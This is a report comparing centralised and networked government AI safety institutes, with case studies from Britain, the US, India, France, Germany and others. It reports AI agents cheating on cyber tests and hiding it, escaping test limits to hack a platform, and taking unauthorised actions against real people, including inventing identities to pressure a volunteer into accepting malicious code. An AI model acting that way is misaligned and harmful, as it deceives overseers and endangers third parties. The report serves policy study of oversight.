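# Centralized or Networked Government Capacity for AI Safety Research and Evaluation

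## What public AI safety capacity does and what it means to centralize it

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. By that autumn, seven jurisdictions had a similar body. Their names vary, and Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain put this work in one organisation, while India and France spread it across linked centres, as Germany does in its first phase. It is not yet clear which arrangement produces better tests and research, and the answer may differ by task.

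*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were part of government, relied on technical experts and dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. None had hard regulatory powers. Such an institute can tell a minister that a model is dangerous, but it cannot order the developer not to release it. The European Union's AI Office does comparable testing but also enforces the EU's AI Act.

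### What the institutes do

Araujo and colleagues sort the work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations running through all three. Sorting by task helps in deciding how to organise the work, because tasks differ in how much secrecy, speed and staff they need. The five main tasks are evaluation, safety research, situation reports for ministers, standards and methods, and advice in an emergency. Most public examples come from Britain. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that, of the three institutes they examined, only Britain's had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

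An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or whether a persistent user can talk it into ignoring its restrictions. In a British test of five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

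An institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and in Britain the developer can refuse. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote in September that the two companies would reportedly not let the British institute test new models; it was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The institute was still publishing findings from pre-deployment tests in December. Access also comes in degrees. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, distinguish between querying a model from outside and examining its internals, and between testing it before and after the developer tunes it. They expect the kind of access to affect how much an evaluation can establish.

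Testing continues after release, and testers don't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is useful to ministers because it is roughly the time between a cyber capability first appearing behind a company's controls and anyone being able to download it.

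Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended, or to catch them when they do not. Much of their work grows out of testing. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop it before it does harm. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-deployment tests, that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. The institute also funds outside research. It puts its funding at £66 million a year and its grants at more than £15 million.

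A situation report informs ministers about the current state of the technology and what may come next. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety techniques "have significant limitations". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham repeated that conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute also publishes a version of this work, the Frontier AI Trends Report, which ministers intend to use in policy decisions, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

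Work on standards and methods helps other people test and build AI more safely. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offered to help developers work out practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it did not seek to mandate anything. Japan's institute planned in 2024 to work mainly on standards and methods, using research and evaluations from institutes abroad and doing no research and development of its own.

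Governments also need AI safety expertise in emergencies. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what the government thought of the incident, what reporting rules applied, and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough. She requested a reply within two weeks. During an incident, a minister may have only hours to respond, and needs advisers who already know how such agents behave.

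Companies test their own models, and a few nonprofit groups test them too, but Variengien and Martinet give two reasons why a government might not want to rely on their results. Developers have no common quality standard for their evaluations, and some national security tests need secret information that only authorised public bodies may handle. Araujo and colleagues add that governmental status has probably helped institutes negotiate access, because a company that refuses risks stronger enforcement later. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the aim as understanding these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

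### Four choices behind one word

People call a body "centralized" on the strength of four different decisions:

- who employs the staff;
- where the staff sit;
- who sets the agenda;
- who holds the access to models, and the findings.

A government can decide each of these separately. It can employ people in a new organisation or in existing ones. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think tank brief, contrasts Britain and the United States, which built new institutes, with Singapore, which gave the role to an existing centre. France's evaluation centre drew on two established bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the measurement laboratory LNE.

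Centralizing employment does not require putting all staff in one place. Variengien and Martinet note that the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near the engineers it wanted to hire. Its staff in Britain and San Francisco then had the same employer and the same agenda.

An institute can also set an agenda for people it does not employ. With grants, the funder chooses the problems and researchers work on them at their own universities. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop whose participants listed coordinating third parties as one role an institute could play, alongside evaluating models and developing standards.

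Government bodies with access to a model usually also receive the findings from testing it, but findings can be shared more or less widely than access. In 2024 Anthropic let the British institute evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute received the results without testing the model itself. Several centres could also test the same model and report only to one ministry.

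The British institute employs its staff and sets their agenda centrally, but research happens in more dispersed places. Calling the institute "centralized" hides which of these features matters for a given task. For example, a rule about secrets concerns who holds the model and has little bearing on who should pay the salaries.

### Four designs

Most arrangements resemble one of four designs. In a single institute, one organisation employs the staff, sets the agenda and has the access to models. In a hub-and-spoke design, a central body sets priorities and passes work to partner centres, which deal mainly with the hub rather than with each other. A virtual institute has a name and a remit, but its staff remain employed by existing organisations. A federation of peers is a network of separate institutes that cooperate by agreement, with no centre able to direct them. A node is any centre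 in a network, including the hub.

| Design | Employer | Location | Agenda | Model access and findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single institute | One organisation | Usually one main site, sometimes with branches | The institute | The institute |
| Hub-and-spoke | The hub and each partner centre | Several sites | Mainly the hub | Mainly the hub, which passes on what a partner needs |
| Virtual institute | Existing organisations | Wherever those organisations already are | A joint board, a coordinator or a ministry | Depends on the agreement between members |
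| Federation of peers | Each institute separately | Each institute's own site | Each institute, with joint projects by agreement | Each institute, with sharing by agreement |

These are pure types. Real bodies mix them, and vary most in the last column. A virtual institute might give one trusted member all the model access, making it highly centralized in access but dispersed in employment. A hub might have formal control of the agenda but too little money to make partners follow it. An organisation chart alone therefore does not show which design a country has.

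### The argument for concentration

1. A research group below a certain size, its critical mass, does markedly worse work than a larger one.
2. When people at separate sites work on the same problem, joining up their work takes time and money and reduces what they produce. This loss is the coordination cost.
3. Few people can test frontier models well. They cluster in a few places and prefer to work where others like them already do.
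4. Every further organisation that holds an unreleased model or a dangerous finding is one more place from which it can leak. Developers and security agencies will share less as the number grows.
5. A government's budget for this work is limited, so each new centre takes people and money from the others.
6. Therefore a government should put its people, money and access in one institute.

The first two premises are about how research gets done and would apply to chemistry as much as to AI. The fourth is more specific to AI, because an evaluation can show how to get past a model's safeguards, which makes the result worth stealing. Variengien and Martinet point out that information about a model's capabilities is often commercially sensitive and can affect national security, which already makes it hard for countries to share.

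### The argument for networks

1. The relevant expertise is already scattered over universities, public laboratories and security agencies, and much of it will not move to a new employer.
2. Every evaluator makes mistakes. If only one has access to a model, nobody else can repeat the test and find them.
3. Separate evaluators will use different enough methods, data and assumptions that they do not all make the same mistake. Mistakes that several evaluators share for want of such differences are correlated errors.
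4. A government can redirect, shrink or close a single body with one decision. Several bodies with their own employers and budgets are harder to turn all at once.
5. Therefore a government should spread its capacity over several centres.

On the second premise, Araujo and colleagues record two views of overlap between institutions. It can be duplication that wastes effort and blurs responsibility, or it can be an additional line of defence. Relying on a sole evaluator also carries the risk that it has to stop. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous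 capabilities* (2026).

The fourth premise has a recent, though mild, example. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science ministry and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. A single announcement, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, covered both changes. The institute kept its mission, but a different prime minister could use the same power to change it.

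Both sides could accept every premise about research and secrecy in the first list and every premise about error and redirection in the second, but they would still disagree about how large each effect is, and for which tasks.

### The earlier debate about international governance

The same vocabulary appears in an older discussion of global AI governance. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether AI needs a central international organisation. They define centralisation as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of AI issues sits under a single global institution. They treat it as a spectrum, with trade near the centralised end because of the World Trade Organization and environmental policy much nearer the other. Their evidence comes from the history of treaties.

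The arguments for a central body are power and efficiency. Trade rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Scattered organisations each have to find their own machine learning experts, and poorer states struggle to take part in all of them. But centralization is slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Nineteen countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, while the Uruguay Round of trade talks, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A central body may also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, and it may fail to adapt when the problem changes, whereas a scattered system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once.

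Cihon and colleagues concluded that the effect of centralisation depends on how the central body is designed. A capable body with a manageable mandate would be an improvement, but locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. For the time being, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies organised themselves.

That study concerns authority among sovereign states, which no one can compel to join. A national government arranging its own laboratories has no treaty to negotiate. Britain announced a taskforce in April 2023 and had an institute by November, so the slowness of the Kyoto Protocol is a poor guide to how long this takes. Such a government also doesn't have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because most of these institutes make no binding rules. They produce tests, research and advice, which need to be correct and arrive in time. This raises questions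 that a study of treaties didn't need to consider, such as how large a research group must be and who may hold an unreleased model.

Some of the older points also apply within a country. Duplicate hiring of scarce experts is still wasteful, and a single body is still a single target for pressure. Forum shopping, or taking an issue to whichever venue suits you, has a counterpart where access is voluntary, because a developer can choose its evaluator. Some companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work.

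## Single institutes: Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each announced a single institute in November 2023. Three years later, the British institute has about eight times the budget of the American one, tests leading models before release and writes directly to the prime minister. The American institute has changed its name twice and lost two directors in 2026. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Both countries chose the same basic design, so something else must explain most of the difference.

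### How the British institute is built

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate, a division inside a government department. No Act of Parliament sets out its role, so ministers can change its remit or leadership without new legislation. The institute developed within the science ministry and has answered to the Cabinet Office since July 2026, although its website still lists it under the science ministry.

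AISI says its unusual structure lets it "operate like a startup", and it has grown fast. In early 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. It now has more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and a budget of about £66 million a year.

Evaluators need computing power as well as people. Working with the security firm Irregular, AISI found that testers must let recent models process a great deal of text before their full cyber abilities appear. In another study, AISI raised the limit on the computing power that agents could use, which changed their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to move. An evaluator without enough computing power for long runs will therefore tend to underrate the models it tests.

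Between February and late October 2026, the AI Security Institute published about forty posts on its work, many reporting evaluations of named models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Other teams attack safeguards, study how AI systems influence people, work on chemical and biological risks, or build tools. In February the institute described an automated method for finding prompts that defeat the best-defended systems. In October it tested whether removing dangerous material from a protein model's training data makes the model safer. The filtering worked, but further training could undo its effect.

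The institute's Alignment Project funds outside researchers who work on making AI systems behave as intended. It chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. Contributions from partners brought its total funding to £27 million.

### What Britain's success can prove

A government that looks at this record might reason as follows:

1. Britain put its staff, agenda and model access in one institute.
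2. That institute has done good work.
3. It did good work because it was centralized.
4. Other countries that centralize will get similar results.

Britain mostly fits the description of a single institute, though its evaluation is more centralized than its safety research. AISI employs its evaluators and holds the access to models. But the Alignment Project's 60 safety research grants went to people outside the institute, and AISI has worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the developers themselves.

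There is also good evidence that AISI's work is valuable. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Evidence from developers is more convincing, because they have no reason to flatter a foreign government. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI and Anthropic list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI in the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but none found by its American counterpart.

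It is harder to say how often these findings changed what a company did. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, calls the institute's work "invaluable". It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The claim that centralization caused Britain's success is weak because Britain had at least four other advantages: money, an early start, nearby AI developers and the prime minister's support.

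Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, according to Transformer. Congress allocates the American institute $10 million a year, and a federal technology fund has lent it another $10 million over two years, which brings its 2026 total to about $15 million. A network with AISI's £66 million a year might also have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The American body is a single institute too, and with $10 million it has published far less.

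Britain also started early. Its taskforce began in April 2023, and by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release. Developers got used to working with it, and other governments adopted its software before they had any of their own. Centralization may have helped, because one new team can start work sooner than several existing bodies that must first negotiate who does what. But the United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain, so starting early was not enough by itself.

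Being near developers wasn't enough to make an institute influential either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. AISI recruited from DeepMind within months of launching and expanded a research partnership with it in December 2025. Most countries have no comparable developer presence. The United States has the largest, yet its institute has had less influence than Britain's.

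The two countries differ more clearly in how much support their institutes have had from the top. Rishi Sunak launched the British institute at a summit he had convened. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, also warned Andy Burnham in their November letter that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. Burnham then called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, The Straits Times reported. Having a single institute may have helped here too, because a prime minister can get to know one team and its director more easily than six university centres.

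Britain's experience therefore shows that a single institute can do very good work when it has money and political support, but nobody has tested whether a network with the same money and support would have done worse. According to Transformer, copying the British model would probably not be feasible or effective even in the United States, because the two governments work so differently. A country with a tenth of the budget and no AI developers nearby has even less reason to expect Britain's results.

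### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses for cyber tests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert humans.

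AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it did both to measure the most the models could do. Staff had judged this risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew.

AISI also had no system built to monitor evaluations as they ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Mistakes in some task instructions had led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

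Once the alert came, staff acted fast. Within an hour they had ended all evaluation runs and isolated the machines, and they also cut internal access to the most capable models. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It announced several changes:

- staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, where before it had been the default in this kind of test;
- the simulated networks get finer controls over what an agent can reach;
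- live monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task;
- staff check that the intended route to a solution works.

It also began auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Most evaluation activity resumed around the start of October, about two months after the alert. Some results came out sooner, including tests AISI published on 28 September in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

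For two months, a fault in one organisation's test set-up held back most of Britain's public testing of frontier models. A second centre with its own machines and its own access to the models could have continued some of that testing. This is a drawback of the single-institute design even when the institute is well run.

But a second centre might well have made the same mistake. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice among frontier evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported their own incidents. Centres that copy each other's methods would share such errors. AISI's security team caught the traffic, and a smaller centre might have taken longer to notice it. Five centres running such tests would each need live monitoring, and a gap at any one could let an agent reach the public. The incident is a better argument for one well-equipped reserve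 than for dividing the institute into many small parts.

It also raises the question of who can check the institute. AISI investigated itself and published its findings, including its own errors. It turned to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review.

### The criticisms of autumn 2026

AISI had not yet resumed most of its testing when its access to new models came into doubt in late September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the problem to the US Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, a request first reported by Politico. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to *US reverses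 course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The episode lasted 17 days, and AISI had no power under British law to end it sooner.

The MPs' committee addressed this weakness in a November report that lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI. The gaps include no legal powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The MPs wanted the government to legislate while protecting the institute's voluntary relationships with companies and its access to talent. They did not propose replacing the institute.

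The AI Security Institute has not asked for powers of its own. In October it presented itself as one contributor of expertise to "an industry-wide effort" on standards. A reasonable argument for leaving it without powers is that a developer may show more to an evaluator that can't punish it. Legal powers would also have limits. The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company with contrary instructions from Washington would then have to choose which government to obey, and it might release the model later in Britain or not at all.

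None of this counts much against having only one institute, because five British centres would have had no more power to obtain Mythos 5.1 than the single institute had.

The complaint that AISI is too narrow is more about design. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it depends too heavily on access to models before release, which it can no longer take for granted. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems for customers, and to work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do.

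Over the past year or so, AISI has published research on political persuasion, fraud, flattery by chatbots, AI-generated images of child abuse and the effect of AI on office work. Its research is fairly broad, but its standing with ministers and other governments depends on early access to models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that their proposal risks overstretching the institute's technical staff, and they name research funding as a job it should avoid, although it already does some. They still want to give it the assurance work because "no other public body is currently better placed". A country that puts its experts in one place will keep running into this problem, because each new task goes to the institute that already has the skills and no other body gets the chance to develop them.

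### The American institute

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute. The government put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST has a reputation for careful, neutral work, but it has little power over other agencies and none over AI developers.

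On $10 million a year, NIST couldn't have hired the specialists needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. These specialists often hold security clearances and already work for other agencies. So in November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, whose members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and included ten national laboratories. The American institute was formally centralized but relied on other employers for some of its most sensitive expertise, much like the hub of a hub-and-spoke design.

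In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new remit. It was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted, although observers had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding AI up.

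The pressure grew in 2026, as the White House became more interested in testing. Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. The administration began to rethink its hands-off approach, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and CAISI signed new voluntary testing agreements with companies. But the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without giving a reason.

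On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave a central part of the work to other agencies. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when developers and researchers could see the results.

A week later Amrith Ramkumar, citing unnamed sources, reported in the Wall Street Journal that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described the order as a pause while the government put the new arrangements in place.

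The pause has continued. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House supporting the NSA's role but asking the administration to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

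By then Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, was leaving or had already left after a few months in the job. The head of NIST now also serves as acting director. By mid-October the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

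CAISI also had little say in the decisions its testing might have informed, so having one expert body did not ensure that people in power listened to it. CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's two models, Mythos and Fable, days before the administration restricted foreign access to both, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on that model's capabilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended much more on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

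### Whether a network would have been harder to redirect

The American case supports the claim that a government can easily redirect a single body. In about 16 months, the administration changed CAISI's name twice and altered its remit, leadership, publications and reporting lines, none of which required a vote in Congress.

The White House weakened CAISI partly by dispersing its work, rather than by seizing the institute and changing its direction. CAISI went on testing models but lost its public voice. It also lost its central role, partly because the president spread its work over three other agencies. The NSA and CISA, which once lent CAISI expertise as members of the TRAINS taskforce, now run a process that CAISI does not lead.

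CAISI's legal position made this easier, because no statute defines its job. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would write its current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Even then, a president could underfund it or appoint a weak director, but could not abolish it without Congress. Britain's institute has no statute protecting it either. It has kept its mission because successive prime ministers wanted it to. A law would protect it less than one would protect CAISI, because a British government usually has the votes to repeal a law.

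Closeness to the head of government can also help or harm an institute. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could now be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought the White House connection might bring CAISI more prominence and money. The British institute has gained both from its closeness to Downing Street, but a hostile prime minister could use that closeness to silence it.

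A network of federal offices would probably have done no better than CAISI, because all of them would have answered to the same president, who instructed three agencies in a single order. The administration's cuts also extended beyond one institute. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a "gutting of agencies" that undermines trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI at all.

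A network that included universities, state governments and nonprofits would have been harder to silence, because the White House doesn't employ their staff. The White House could have withdrawn federal grants, which would have hurt any centre with no other income, but centres with their own money could have kept testing open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and publishing the results. Tests before release would have been much easier to block. A request from the White House was enough to keep new models from an allied government's institute for 17 days, and a university laboratory would have had even less leverage.

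Partners abroad can also publish findings. In July, after the reported halt, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found it trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks. The White House had no obvious reason to suppress that result, so it is unclear whether a joint finding that embarrassed an American developer would also have been published.

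## Hub-and-spoke and virtual institutes: India, Canada, China, France and Germany

India, Canada, China, France and Germany mostly linked the organisations that already employed their experts, whereas Britain and the United States each hired people into a new organisation. The five arrangements differ considerably in who makes decisions and how much money the linked organisations receive.

| Country | Who employs the staff | Who decides | Money for the nodes | Output |
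|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Universities, companies and a government hub | The IT ministry | Project grants from a pot of about $2.5 million over five years | 13 research projects chosen by October 2025 |
| Canada | A ministry, a federal research council and universities | The ministry; the charity CIFAR runs the academic grants | A share of C$50 million over five years | Research grants, joint tests with other countries |
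| China | The member institutions | The members, by agreement | No public central budget | Representation abroad; members publish their own tests |
| France | Four existing public bodies | The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | None announced at the launch | Joint tests with other countries |
| Germany (first phase) | Two federal agencies | The digital and interior ministries | None announced at the launch | Exchanges with foreign institutes |

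### India: spokes without much of a hub

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a hub-and-spoke institute on 30 January 2025. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. Universities, research bodies and companies join as spokes by taking on projects, and keep their own staff. The IT ministry runs the mission and chooses the projects.

Observers disagree about whether India's institute exists yet. In July 2026 ministers said they were still establishing it. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, counted India among the countries that already have one. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, lists nine such countries, including China but not India. The title of Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*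 (2026), a commentary from 1 October, also suggests that India has none. The commentary warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world.

The spokes have produced more visible work than the hub. By October 2025 the ministry had chosen 13 projects, eight of them before it announced the institute. Researchers at Indian universities are working on ways to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, reduce bias and detect faked voices during a call. This work is useful, but none of it tests each new frontier model for dangerous abilities. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 gave the institute a role in testing and research. Ten months later, after the incidents with AI agents in summer 2026, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described a renewed debate over whether India needs independent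 testing.

The German agencies began work within about two months of a decision. The Indian government had no trouble finding spokes but was slow to build the hub, the most centralized part of the design. Hub-and-spoke designs can still be slow, because a hub has to agree on terms with each partner.

The budget was also tiny. In March 2024, the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission's safe and trusted AI program, which pays for the projects, got 205 million rupees, or about $2.5 million. The British institute spends that much in under two weeks. Computing power got more than 200 times as much as the safety program. A single institute in Delhi couldn't have seriously tested frontier models on $2.5 million either.

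So political priority is probably the best explanation, and the small budget follows from it. India cares a lot about AI and hosted the international AI summit in February 2026. But according to analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), India is not yet advancing the frontier, so it is more immediately concerned with spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences. The design may have made the delay easier to tolerate, since a ministry that funds new projects every year appears to be making progress even if no one is building the hub.

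### Canada, China and France

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, somewhat less than Congress gives the American institute. The Canadian institute is part of the federal innovation ministry and has two research arms. CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, funds academics who propose their own projects and stay at their universities. The National Research Council, a federal body with its own laboratories, works on problems the government sets.

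CIFAR had run Canada's national AI research strategy since 2017, so it already knew most of the people it might want to fund. In 2025 it chose its first two larger safety teams, one to protect courts from AI-generated evidence and one to reduce bias against speakers of dialects. Their work differs considerably from the cyber and biological tests that the British institute mostly runs. A funder that asks academics for ideas will get the problems academics want to work on, so it has to use its other arm to cover the remaining problems.

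China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The members employ their own staff and fund their own work. The association is formally a virtual institute, but it operates as something close to a federation of peers because it has no evident power to direct its members.

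The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, and its members do a good deal of research. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. But the laboratory would probably have done this without the association. Research by members does not by itself show that a network works, because the network may have contributed only its name.

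France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. It links four public bodies and has no legal existence of its own:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the computer science institute;
- LNE, the national measurement laboratory;
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who examine digital platforms.

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise jointly steer INESIA. France chose the institute's member bodies well, since LNE had evaluated AI systems for more than a decade, ANSSI can handle secret information, and Inria employs many machine learning researchers. But all four members already had full workloads before INESIA existed. Even if the steering group agrees that a new model needs testing this week, the director of each body still has to take staff off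 other work.

### Germany: a virtual start

Germany endorsed the idea of national AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but took two years to decide to set up its own. Anthropic's Claude Mythos made the decision urgent. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported that the German government at first had no access to the model, while Germans were publicly debating whether attackers could use it against German banks. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* noted that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release.

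On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, approved a German AI Safety and Security Institute. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the next day that it would follow the British example, bring together world-class experts and test new models quickly. The government had no existing institute, so it began with a virtual one.

Its core, or "nucleus", consists of two federal agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, covers security, mainly against cyberattacks, and answers to the interior ministry. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety more broadly and answers to the digital ministry for this work. BNetzA regulates networks such as electricity and telecommunications, and recently took on a central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany.

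*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In early August a digital ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed that the nucleus was already at work. The government announced the formal start in Berlin on 31 August, twelve weeks after the council's decision. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted that there was no photo call and little ceremony.

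Twelve weeks is fast. A new organisation would have needed a director, a legal form and a building before starting work, while the BSI already had cybersecurity staff and was in contact with Anthropic. The BSI had also taken part in an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul the previous December.

It is unclear how much new capacity the launch of Germany's AI safety institute created. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reported that the announcement gave no budget or number of posts, and that the two ministries did not answer a question about them. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) said the institute was "exchanging notes" with France, Britain and the EU's AI Office. Neither report mentioned a completed model evaluation.

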